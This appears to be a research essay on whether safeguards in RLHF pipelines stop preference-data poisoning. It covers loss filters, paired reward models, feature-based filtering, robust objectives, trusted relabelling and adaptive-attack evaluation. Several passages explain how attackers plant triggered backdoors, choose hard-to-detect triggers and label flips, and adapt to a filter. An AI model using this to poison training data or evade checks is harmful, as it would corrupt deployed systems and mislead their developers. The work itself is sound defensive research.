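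Even an unpoisoned filter can flag mostly honest labels when poisoning is rare. Rando and Tramèr's dataset has about 42,500 pairs, so a 5% poisoning rate means 2,125 false labels. Their clean reward model disagreed with about 27% of honest labels. A filter that caught every false label and also flagged those disagreements would flag about 13,000 pairs, of which only 16% would be poisoned. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, that share falls below 2%. Discarding every flagged pair would remove more than a quarter of the honest data. Relabelling them would replace about 10,900 human judgments with the filter's own, from which the new reward model would learn little that the filter hadn't already learned.

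A stricter threshold helps if the false labels are blatant. If the filter's probabilities are accurate, at most 5% of honest labels can have a probability of 0.05 or less. Discarding only labels at or below 0.05 would remove all the false labels in the example and at most about 2,000 honest ones, so at least half of the discarded pairs would be poisoned.

An adaptive attacker would avoid blatant pairs. The attack in *RLHFPoison* already does this by reversing labels only on pairs with a small reward gap. For a gap of 0.2, reversing the label raises the loss from 0.60 to 0.80. The clean reward model misranked about 30% of ordinary test pairs, and every misranked pair has a loss above 0.69, so many honest labels look at least as suspicious as the reversed ones. This helps explain why discarding the 5% of pairs with the highest loss weakened the attack without stopping it.

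### What memorization does to a loss filter

Because a reward model can memorize false labels, it also matters when the developer measures the loss. Cohere found that its reward models memorized so much that performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data.

Verhoeven and colleagues measured memorization pair by pair. They trained 25 copies of a reward model with 1 billion parameters on different subsets of the data, so that 20 copies trained on any given pair and five did not. They then compared the probability that the two groups gave to the human label. The models had learned most of the labels they trained on, including some that the held-out models predicted badly. A filter that measures loss at the end of training would therefore probably pass many false labels, simply because the model has memorized them. (The researchers planted no false labels and tested no filter, so this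 is an inference.)

Their design also suggests a better filter. They held out all of a user's pairs together, so none of the five held-out models was trained on that user's data. If only one dishonest annotator used a trigger, those models would have no training examples of it and would probably give the false label a value close to the clean filter's 0.05. Two colluding annotators who used the same trigger would defeat this filter unless the developer happened to hold them out together.

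But a held-out filter is itself biased against refusals. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models generalize readily to pairs in which the preferred response complies with the request, but usually have to memorize pairs in which it refuses. The filter would therefore flag many labels from honest annotators that favour refusals. Removing those labels would make the reward model less safe even without an attacker.

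### Two reward models that filter for each other

A model that filters its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. To avoid this, *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduces Collaborative Reward Modeling, which trains two reward models at once. In each batch, each model picks the pairs with the lowest loss, and the other model trains on them. At the start of every epoch, the method sorts the dataset from clear pairs to difficult ones so that the two models learn at a similar pace.

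In several datasets, 20% or 40% of the labels were reversed at random. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on Anthropic's data.

| Method | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| One model filters for itself | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| Two models filter for each other, unsorted data | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
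| Full method | 77.6 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

Mutual filtering clearly beats self-filtering, and it also beats an ordinary ensemble of two independently trained reward models, which scored 68.8. But the full method gained 11 points when no labels had been reversed and 10 points when 40% had, so most of its benefit cannot come from removing the reversed labels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain on unaltered data to unreliable labels already in it. On test pairs from Anthropic's dataset, the gain with 40% of labels reversed was only about one point.

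Another measurement, the share of high-loss pairs with false labels, is closer to what a defender needs. With 40% of labels randomly flipped, 83% of the pairs in the highest-loss 40% were false under mutual filtering, compared with 78% under standard training. A reward model trained in the standard way was therefore already fairly good at detecting random flips.

Nobody has tested the method on a trigger. As in an ensemble, a consistent backdoor would teach both models the same thing. The outcome may depend on how quickly they learn it. If both models learn to favour refusals first, the triggered pairs will have high losses and the models may keep filtering them out. However, the method discards a fixed share of each batch, 20% in the runs without reversed labels. Sorting the data puts the most suspicious pairs at the end of the epoch, and if the batches follow that order, the models still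 train on 80% of even the most suspicious batch.

### Filtering by what the responses contain

A filter can examine the responses instead of the loss. *SAFER* identifies 32 internal features of a reward model that relate to safety, such as one that responds to discriminatory content. For each response, it adds up the safe features, subtracts the unsafe ones and divides by the response's length. A preference pair's score is the preferred response's result minus the rejected response's, so a low score suggests that annotators preferred the less safe answer.

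Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised the reward models' safety scores from 92.3 to 94.2 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the 3-billion-parameter model. Removing 4% according to reward gaps gave scores of only 92.8 and 94.5, hardly different from those after removing pairs at random. Removing more than 4% did not improve safety further.

The researchers ran this filter on the original data but not on the data they had poisoned. It could be highly effective against their attack, which reverses the labels of the highest-scoring pairs. Reversing a label also reverses the sign of the score, so if the features stayed the same, the poisoned pairs would fall to the bottom of the ranking, where the filter removes pairs first. The developer would have to find the features with a clean reward model, though, since a backdoored one might represent a harmful answer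 differently when the trigger is present. The safety features also wouldn't help against poisoning that promotes longer answers or praise for Coca Cola.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses similar features to repair a trained reward model instead of its data. The method suppresses features that become unusually active on manipulated inputs, including prompts with the "SUDO" trigger. To find those features, the developer needs matching examples with and without the manipulation, so they must already know or guess the trigger.

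### Soft labels and robust objectives

A developer can also keep every pair and limit how much each one counts. With a soft label, the reward model learns that the chosen response is better with probability $q$ instead of with certainty. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_q = -q\log\sigma(g) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-g)$$

where $g$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. It is lowest at $g = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Cohere uses $q = 0.999$ for its most trusted pairs, which corresponds to a gap of 6.9, and $q = 0.5$ for trusted ties, which corresponds to zero.

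If every triggered label had $q = 0.8$, the poisoned gap could not go below about -1.4. Under the idealized training used in earlier sections, the policy would then refuse 69% of triggered requests instead of 55%. But Cohere bases some of its soft labels on how strongly annotators say they prefer a response, and a dishonest annotator can always report a strong preference. In one dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward model fitted training pairs better when users preferred one response more strongly, but fitted held-out pairs only a little better. Their training loss used those ratings, so a reward model might learn an exaggerated false preference especially well.

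R3M, a method from *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024), gives each pair its own correction $\delta_i$, with a penalty that keeps most corrections at zero:

$$\min_{r,\,\delta}\ \sum_i \Big[-\log\sigma(g_i + \delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|\Big]$$

A large correction $\delta_i$ marks a label as a probable error. Without the correction, the loss gradient with respect to a pair's score gap has magnitude $\sigma(-g_i)$, which is close to 1 when the model scores the rejected response far above the preferred one. Optimizing $\delta_i$ caps this magnitude at $\lambda$. The cap works well when honest labels on similar pairs push the scores in the opposite direction. Triggered prompts may have no such labels, in which case the cap would slow the learning of the backdoor but not reverse it.

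Researchers still usually test robust objectives on random noise, and these objectives don't always outperform standard training. Zhang and colleagues compared three of them (cDPO, rDPO and ROPO), adapted for reward models. With 40% of labels reversed, all three had lower average accuracy than standard training.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* is an exception, because it defends against an attacker who chooses which labels to reverse. Its main method, Trim-K, makes no attempt to work out which labels are false. It discards the $K$ pairs whose reversal could do the most damage, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of false labels. For a policy that is log-linear in fixed features, the possible damage from pair $i$ is

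$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x,y_c) - \psi(x,y_r) \rVert$$

where $\psi$ gives a response's features. Reversing the label swaps the two responses and leaves $s_i$ unchanged, so an attacker who can only reverse labels can't hide a pair from the filter. If the dataset has $N$ pairs and $s_{(K+1)}$ is the largest score left after trimming, the surviving false labels can shift the gradient by at most $K s_{(K+1)}/(N-K)$. The developer also pays for the honest pairs that the method discards.

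The main experiments reversed 30% of 160,000 pairs and measured how far the policy moved from one trained on clean data. When the attack hit the most influential pairs, trimming cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. An attack that steered the policy towards a chosen target was much harder to stop. The best defence, which combined trimming with regularization, left a distance of 0.118, only 9% better than regularization alone. At lower poisoning rates, the loss of honest data could outweigh the benefit of the defence, so these results are a weak basis for predicting what happens at 5% or less. The developer also has to guess $K$, and the guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low.

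A refusal and a detailed harmful answer probably have very different features, so Trim-K might remove many triggered pairs. For the same reason, it would remove many of the honest pairs that teach a model to refuse.

### Noticing that the labels are corrupt

Suspected poisoning could justify expensive filtering, but ordinary tests give developers little reason to suspect it. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on Anthropic's data after reversing some labels. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap was more sensitive. It fell by half when 16% of labels were false for the small model and 33% for the large one.

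The results depended heavily on which labels Wu reversed. The table shows how often the smaller model's choices differed from those of a model trained on clean data.

| Labels reversed | Choices that changed |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, on the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, on the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Reversing labels on close pairs did almost as much damage as assigning every label at random. A loss filter is also worst at finding these false labels. Reversing fewer labels can do less damage. In *RLHFPoison*, reversing 5% of labels on close pairs lowered the reward model's safety accuracy by only about one point.

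Wu could detect corruption at 10% by comparing groups of models trained with different random seeds, and from 20% by testing a single model. Wu notes that these methods require several trained models or a reference known to be clean, which developers don't normally have. Wu also cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used public preference dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, yet it went unnoticed for months after release, until someone inspected the data by hand. If an accidental error that large can go unnoticed, a deliberate change to a few percent of the labels probably can too.

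A small trusted sample would supply the missing reference. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the noise rate by having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data. For Rando and Tramèr's dataset, that is about 2,125 pairs, of which about 106 would be poisoned at a 5% poisoning rate and 11 at 0.5%. The overall noise rate would barely reveal them. Looking for strings shared by the pairs whose trusted and original labels conflict would work much better. If trusted labels normally conflict with 27% of honest ones, the chance of a conflict on all 11 pairs containing the same rare string is less than one in a million.

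This would expose the trigger "SUDO", but not every trigger. *RLHFPoison* criticizes such unique words as easy to spot and instead uses "How", which opens a large share of ordinary questions. It also reverses labels on pairs of responses that are close in quality, where a trusted annotator might well agree with the attacker.

### Poisoned pairs with correct labels

These methods all flag labels that seem wrong. But an honest annotator might prefer many of the planted responses in *Best-of-Venom*, as the clean reward model did on the Reddit-based dataset. A majority vote, a clean loss filter or Cohere's ensemble would pass such pairs.

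Counting names might catch a crude version of the attack, since "Coca Cola" would appear far more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones. But where a planted pair sets a favourable mention against an unfavourable one, the name would appear in both responses, so the developer would also have to compare their tone.

*Alignment Tampering* shows that the same problem can arise even when every annotator is honest. Developers often collect preferences on responses written by the model they are training. If that model's biased responses are also better written, annotators will prefer them for their quality. A comparison records which response won but not why, so the reward model learns to reward the bias too. In the experiments, reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection amplified biases including sexist propaganda, brand promotion and the pursuit of goals beyond the user's request.

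The amplification could be strong. Suppose that biased responses win 70% of comparisons because of their quality, and that the reward model attributes the whole advantage to the bias. The reward gap is then $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. If 10% of the policy's answers are biased before training, ideal training raises that share to 21% at $\beta = 1$ and to more than 99% at $\beta = 0.1$.

An attacker could cause this by poisoning the fine-tuning data so that the model writes its best answers when it promotes a brand. Honest annotators would then prefer those answers. Automated relabelling could make the bias worse. Cohere repeatedly generates responses from its latest models, scores them with its reward model and builds new preference pairs from the scores. A reward model that had learned this bias would reproduce it in every new batch, and the labels would agree perfectly with the filter.

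None of the existing robust RLHF methods tested could fully remove the biases without making the responses worse. A better approach might be to show annotators two versions of the same answer that differ only in the suspected bias, so that their choice can't depend on quality, though the developer would first have to suspect the right bias.

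## Whether leaving out the safeguards overstates attacker success

The three full RLHF poisoning experiments omitted nearly all of these safeguards, so they may overstate an attacker's success. But nobody seems to have attacked both a bare research pipeline and one with more of the safeguards and compared the results, and the claim would need to be stated more precisely before anyone could test it.

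Let $S_P(a,\rho)$ be the share of relevant test prompts on which the finished policy does what the attacker wants, when pipeline $P$ faces attack $a$ at poisoning rate $\rho$. A bare pipeline has one reward model and none of the five safeguards, and a full one has all of them. The claim is then

$$S_{\text{full}}(a,\rho) < S_{\text{bare}}(a,\rho)$$

A comparison of attack success with and without safeguards must use the same endpoint, either the reward model or the policy. Rando and Tramèr made a reward model unreliable with 0.5% poisoning but needed 5% to plant the backdoor in the policy, a tenfold difference unrelated to safeguards. The two endpoints can also move in opposite directions. When *RLHFPoison* filtered out the pairs with the highest loss, the poisoned reward model's accuracy on safety rose from 68.95% to 69.93%, yet the policy's harmful answers rose from 9.90% to 11.96%.

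The claim also assumes that an attack's success depends on the share of false labels rather than their number. Hillel and colleagues found the reverse when they used votes to teach a model false financial news. About 100 poisoned examples had a clear effect, and even when 10,000 ordinary examples diluted them, the model picked the falsehood on 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% before the attack. They attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing the model the same way, while ordinary feedback mostly concerns other things and so doesn't push back. But Rando and Tramèr, who used PPO, concluded that the rate matters more than how many poisoned prompts the policy sees. Their 5% was 2,125 pairs. For a developer with a million preference pairs, the same rate would require 50,000 poisoned pairs, while the same number would be only about 0.2% of the dataset.

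### Reasons to think the experiments overstate the danger

Nobody checked the labels in the main runs. To see how much a check could matter, suppose that an attack needs a share $q$ of false pairs in the data that reaches the reward model, and that a filter removes a fraction $f$ of the false pairs and none of the honest ones. The attacker must then supply

$$\rho = \frac{q}{q + (1-f)(1-q)}$$

of the original pairs. With $q = 5\%$ and a filter that catches 90% of false pairs, that comes to 34%, which would put the attack out of reach of almost anyone.

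The answer depends almost entirely on $f$, the share of false pairs the filter catches. A filter that catches half of them raises the requirement only to 9.5%, and one that catches a tenth raises it to 5.5%. These calculated figures ignore the honest pairs that a real filter would discard. Rando and Tramèr point out that a developer can't find the poison just by searching for harmful prompts or answers, because developers collect harmful material on purpose to teach the model what to avoid.

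The experiments also used a single reward model, so there was no model trained on clean data to offset the poisoned model's scores. But adding reward models helps only if the attacker hasn't poisoned their training data too.

Baumgärtner and colleagues fine-tuned their policy on the planted responses in addition to poisoning the reward model's training data. This is probably the strongest reason to think that their experiment overstates what false preference data can do through a reward model. The concern doesn't extend to the other experiments. Rando and Tramèr also included poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning, but they say in a footnote that they did so for simplicity and that the attack works without them. *RLHFPoison* fine-tuned on Stanford's Alpaca dataset, which its attacker did not alter.

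The attackers in *RLHFPoison* and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* could see the whole dataset when choosing which preference labels to flip, which is far more than a real attacker would know. Filtering would change the dataset and could make those choices less effective, at least if the attacker didn't allow for it. But this access can't explain all the results, since Rando and Tramèr's main attack picked its pairs at random.

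### Reasons to think they understate it

The same attacks could also have been stronger. Rando and Tramèr's annotator, for instance, couldn't search for the target model's weak spots, so a better attack might need to poison less than 5% of the preference data, with or without safeguards.

A method built for accidental errors may not help against deliberate ones. *PoisonBench* compared several preference-training methods under attack and found that rDPO, a version of DPO designed to cope with noisy labels, was more vulnerable. Most of the alternatives were also designed for errors that aren't deliberate. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, earlier robust methods for fixed datasets deal with random noise or shifts in the data, while the earlier defence against attackers that it lists is for online training. *SAFER* cites Wu and colleagues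 (2024) as having manipulated models and got past conventional defences by reversing as few as 0.3% of labels.

Because rDPO is a training loss, its failure is arguably little evidence about whether having three people label each pair would protect against poisoning. Rando and Tramèr suspect that RLHF resists poisoning partly because it already has to tolerate disagreement among annotators. This hypothesis seems least likely to hold when the trigger appears in prompts that no honest annotator labels.

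A developer's safeguards may also share a single source of labels. If the filter, the ensemble and the harmlessness model all learned from the same poisoned batch, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and together they will protect less than independent safeguards would. Developers can separate their sources, and a rule-based reward may use no preference labels at all. But published reports rarely give enough detail to show whether anyone has done so.

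Finally, developers may train on feedback from users as well as from hired annotators. Rando and Tramèr warn that preference data gets harder to curate if developers automatically use feedback from a chat interface with millions of untrusted users. OpenAI has trained on users' votes, as in the GPT-4o update. None of the three full experiments included an attacker who poisoned the data as a user.

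Hillel and colleagues tested an attack through user votes, though they trained the policy directly on the votes without a reward model. Asked to choose between two statements about an invented animal called a wag, the model picked the false one 65% of the time after the best version of the attack, up from 5%. Insecure code appeared in 60% of open-ended coding answers. The false facts were much harder to carry over into ordinary answers. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model reverted to its pre-attack answers. The falsehood reached 16% of answers only when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned. The effect was also small under DPO, at about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. User votes therefore widen the attack surface, but a headline figure from a multiple-choice test overstates what users would see, and leaving out safeguards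 does not cause that overstatement.

### A precedent from federated learning

Researchers in federated learning have already tested a similar suspicion. In federated learning, many devices each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and send the changes to a central server, which usually averages them. Anyone who controls some of the devices can send poisoned changes.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, objected that leading attacks assumed control of up to 25% of devices, which would be 250 million phones for Google's keyboard app, with its roughly one billion installations. They reran the attacks, and stronger ones of their own, at rates they considered realistic. When 0.1% of devices trained on poisoned data, accuracy under plain averaging with no defence fell by two percentage points on one dataset (from 83.4% to 81.4%), 1.5 on another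 and 0.1 on a third. With simple defences in place, poisoning even 1% of devices reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings, although Shejwalkar and colleagues had tuned their own attacks to evade each defence.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, similarly conclude that idealized tests often overstate the risk. They tested a wider set of attacks, including backdoors. Earlier researchers often let a fixed number of malicious devices take part in every round of training, while a real server picks devices at random. If a server picks 10 of 100 devices, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a given round. Under practical conditions, several attacks that had looked consistently strong either stopped working or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance.

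The study by Shejwalkar and colleagues is the best evidence that a whole literature on poisoning can overstate attacker success, but it supports the claim about RLHF safeguards less than it first appears to. It covered only attacks that try to lower accuracy on all inputs, where honest data counteracts the attack throughout. A triggered backdoor avoids that resistance. Plain averaging also held up quite well without added defences, so the exaggeration came mostly from assuming unrealistic attackers rather than from leaving out defences.

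For preference poisoning, the corresponding question is who could supply 5% of the labels. Two people could do it among 40 contractors, but among millions of voters it would take an enormous number of accounts, unless a few accounts can vote without limit. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that capping how much data each device contributes was a highly effective defence against poisoned data, and a developer could similarly cap votes per account. With a cap of ten votes, an attacker would need only ten accounts to supply the 100 examples that Hillel and colleagues needed, so the cap would be a small obstacle if success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

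The debate in federated learning continued after more realistic tests. *BadSampler* (2024) accepts the criticism about unrealistic assumptions and responds with a new attack designed for production conditions.

### What the experiments were claiming

Whether a missing safeguard matters depends on what someone concludes from the experiment.

| Conclusion | What an untested safeguard does to it |
|---|---|
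| A reward model trained on unfiltered labels can learn a trigger from a small share of false ones | Nothing |
| In one particular PPO pipeline, the backdoor reached the policy at 5% poisoning | Nothing |
| Carefully chosen flips do more than random ones | Possibly changes it, since a filter may catch one kind more often |
| An attacker would have to poison 5% of a company's data to backdoor its product | Leaves the figure without support |

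One case is enough to show that an attack can work, so Rando and Tramèr's corruption of their reward model still counts as a demonstration even if a company would have used an ensemble. An estimate of the poisoning rate needed to attack a product, however, is a claim about that product's pipeline, which the experiment did not include.

The researchers mostly drew modest conclusions. Rando and Tramèr call RLHF surprisingly robust and suggest that this robustness may be inherent at low poisoning rates. Hillel and colleagues say they want to show a structural weakness in preference training. *RLHFPoison* describes its setting as a real-world scenario, but in its limitations section it describes the work as preliminary and recommends tests in which the attacker sees only a small part of the data.

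Where attacker success is overstated, it is often because someone else has treated a study's laboratory threshold as a forecast. The same mistake can also falsely reassure a developer, who reads that an attack needs 5% poisoning and concludes that it is safe because nobody will ever control 5% of its data. The real threshold could be higher because of the safeguards, or lower because the developer trains for longer or the attacker is more skilled.

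### Why the attacker has to know about the safeguards

If Rando and Tramèr's attack failed against a company's full pipeline, that would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show that the pipeline is safe. The attack wasn't designed to get past the pipeline's safeguards.

Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, dealt with this problem for years. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds the rule that an adaptive attacker moves last, after the developer has completely specified the defence, and gets another turn if the developer then changes it.

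In the notation used above, let $A$ be the set of attacks that the threat model allows and $a_{\text{bare}}$ the strongest of them against the bare pipeline. Then

$$\max_{a \in A} S_{\text{full}}(a,\rho) \;\ge\; S_{\text{full}}(a_{\text{bare}},\rho)$$

The right-hand side, which the company measured, is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. A fair comparison would be between the best attack on the full pipeline and the best attack on the same pipeline without the safeguards.

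In the running example, an ensemble that takes the lowest score withstands one poisoned member when the gap is -2.0 but fails when it is -4.0. Someone attacking a single reward model may see little reason to go beyond -2.0, and an attack developed that way would make the ensemble look safer than it is. The same problem arises with filters. If the attacker learns to write pairs that a filter catches 10% of the time instead of 90%, the poisoning rate needed in the earlier calculation falls from 34% back to 5.5%.

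Even researchers who attack their own defences tend not to try hard enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had come with some adaptive test, and substantially weakened every one. A common fault in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Complicated defences were not necessarily harder to beat, because often only one or two parts mattered and an attacker could target those. Similarly, under the Llama 2 rule, the harmlessness model alone determines the reward on a tagged prompt, so an attacker who has corrupted it can ignore the helpfulness model.

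This principle may not fully carry over to poisoning, because Tramèr and colleagues had the defended model's parameters and could try an attack, look at the result and adjust it hundreds of times. A dishonest annotator submits labels, waits for the company to finish training, and may never find out which safeguard caught them. Testing only against an all-knowing attacker would therefore also exaggerate the danger. But attackers can know some details of the pipeline. Meta published the exact threshold in its combination rule, and Cohere described how many people label some of its data. An employee would know more. It makes sense to test an attacker who knows the pipeline and one who doesn't, and to treat real attackers as falling somewhere between them.

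### What outsiders cannot find out

Hillel and colleagues note that commercial systems may include proprietary safeguards that they could not evaluate. They told major providers about the attack, but like everyone else outside these companies, they had no way to try it on a provider's own training pipeline.

Technical reports give only partial information about production safeguards. They tend to describe methods that improved a model, so a rule for spotting dishonest annotators has no obvious place in them. A company may also prefer not to tell attackers about such a rule. The gaps already noted in Cohere's account of its relabelling ensembles and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update are typical. A report also describes one model at one time, and the next model may use different data and graders.

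Companies may have more protection than they describe, as some people who think the experiments overstate the danger infer from this silence, but they may also have more exposure, such as a feedback channel or a purchased dataset that no report mentions. Experience with federated learning is a reason not to assume that unstated protection exists. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine industrial platforms and found that seven had no stated protection against poisoning, despite years of research on how to provide it.

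Companies could settle much of this by testing their own pipelines. A trusted team could add preference pairs with a secret trigger and false labels to a copy of the company's data, count how many survive filtering, and test whether a policy trained on the filtered data responds to the trigger. The company could publish the poisoning rate and the result without revealing how the pipeline works. Even one such result would be more informative than another argument about what companies probably do, although outsiders would have to trust the company's report and the test would have to be repeated whenever the pipeline changed.

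### An experiment that could settle it

Academic researchers could get fairly close with open models. They would build one pipeline in which each of the five safeguards can be turned on or off, attack every version, and record the poisoning rate at which the attack on the policy succeeds.

Five safeguards make $2^5 = 32$ pipelines. Researchers can estimate the effect of each safeguard, and of each pair of safeguards, from half of those, as long as they choose the half carefully and are willing to assume that combinations of three or more have no special effects of their own. Sixteen pipelines, four poisoning rates and three random seeds require

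$$16 \times 4 \times 3 = 192$$

training runs for each type of attacker.

The careful way to choose half the pipelines is to take all those with an even number of safeguards switched on, or all those with an odd number. The bare pipeline has zero and the full pipeline has five, so either half will leave out one of the two pipelines in dispute. The researchers should add the missing one, which takes 12 more runs per attacker. They should probably also run the full pipeline a second time with each safeguard trained on labels from different people, since much seems to depend on whether the safeguards share their data. That makes 18 pipelines and 216 runs per attacker, or 432 runs for two attackers, one who knows the pipeline and one who doesn't. Training each pipeline on clean data with three seeds adds 54, for a total of 486.

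That is a lot of training, but the design uses it efficiently. At each poisoning rate, the estimated effect of a safeguard compares the eight pipelines that have it with the eight that don't, which means 24 runs against 24. If attack success varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error of that estimate would be about 2.9 points. Comparing just two pipelines with three seeds each gives a standard error of 8.2 points, too large to detect anything but a dramatic difference. (The 10 points are a guess, and RLHF runs may vary more than that.)

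Testing the safeguards together also matters because they may interfere with one another. One of the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had been combined with adversarial training, a standard method that trains a model on attacked inputs. The combination classified 32% of attacked images correctly, compared with more than 40% for adversarial training alone. Similarly, a filter could weaken the harmlessness model by removing honest refusals that it needed.

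All the pipelines should perform about equally well before anyone poisons them. Otherwise a safeguard could appear to stop an attack by making the policy worse at everything, including what the attacker wants. Researchers could adjust the KL penalty until the clean policies had similar helpfulness and safety scores. They would also have to keep the number of training steps equal, because longer training alone makes some attacks succeed.

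The main result for each pipeline would be the lowest poisoning rate at which the policy obeys the trigger on, for example, half the test prompts while still behaving well without it. Rates of 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 15% would fall on both sides of Rando and Tramèr's threshold. If an attack failed even at 15%, the researchers could conclude only that its threshold is higher. They should also repeat a few runs with a much larger dataset to test whether the attack's success depends on the rate or the number of false labels.

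Testing the informed attacker would take the most work. Tramèr and colleagues stress that adaptive attacks can't be automated and that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied. Each of the 18 pipelines might need its own attack, developed on smaller models before the runs that count towards the results. A half-hearted attack would make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

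Published work answers only small parts of this question. The closest test is the filter experiment in *RLHFPoison*. Poisoning raised the average answer from 63.1 tokens to 85.6 without the filter and to 76.8 with it, so the increase was about 39% smaller with the filter. But of the four combinations needed to assess even this one safeguard, the paper leaves out the filter applied to clean data. Without that run, we can't tell whether the filter weakened the attack or just makes answers shorter, or whether the extra harmful answers came from the filter alone or from its combination with the poison. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested combinations of attacks, defences and shares of compromised devices in federated learning, so the approach is workable, but there doesn't seem to be a comparable study of RLHF.

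The size of the overstatement could well differ between the two attackers. Suppose that both need to poison 5% of the data when the pipeline has no safeguards, but that with the safeguards the uninformed attacker needs 15% and the informed attacker 5.5%. The existing experiments would then overstate the threat from an ordinary dishonest annotator by a factor of three, but would barely overstate the threat from someone who had seen the company's design documents.
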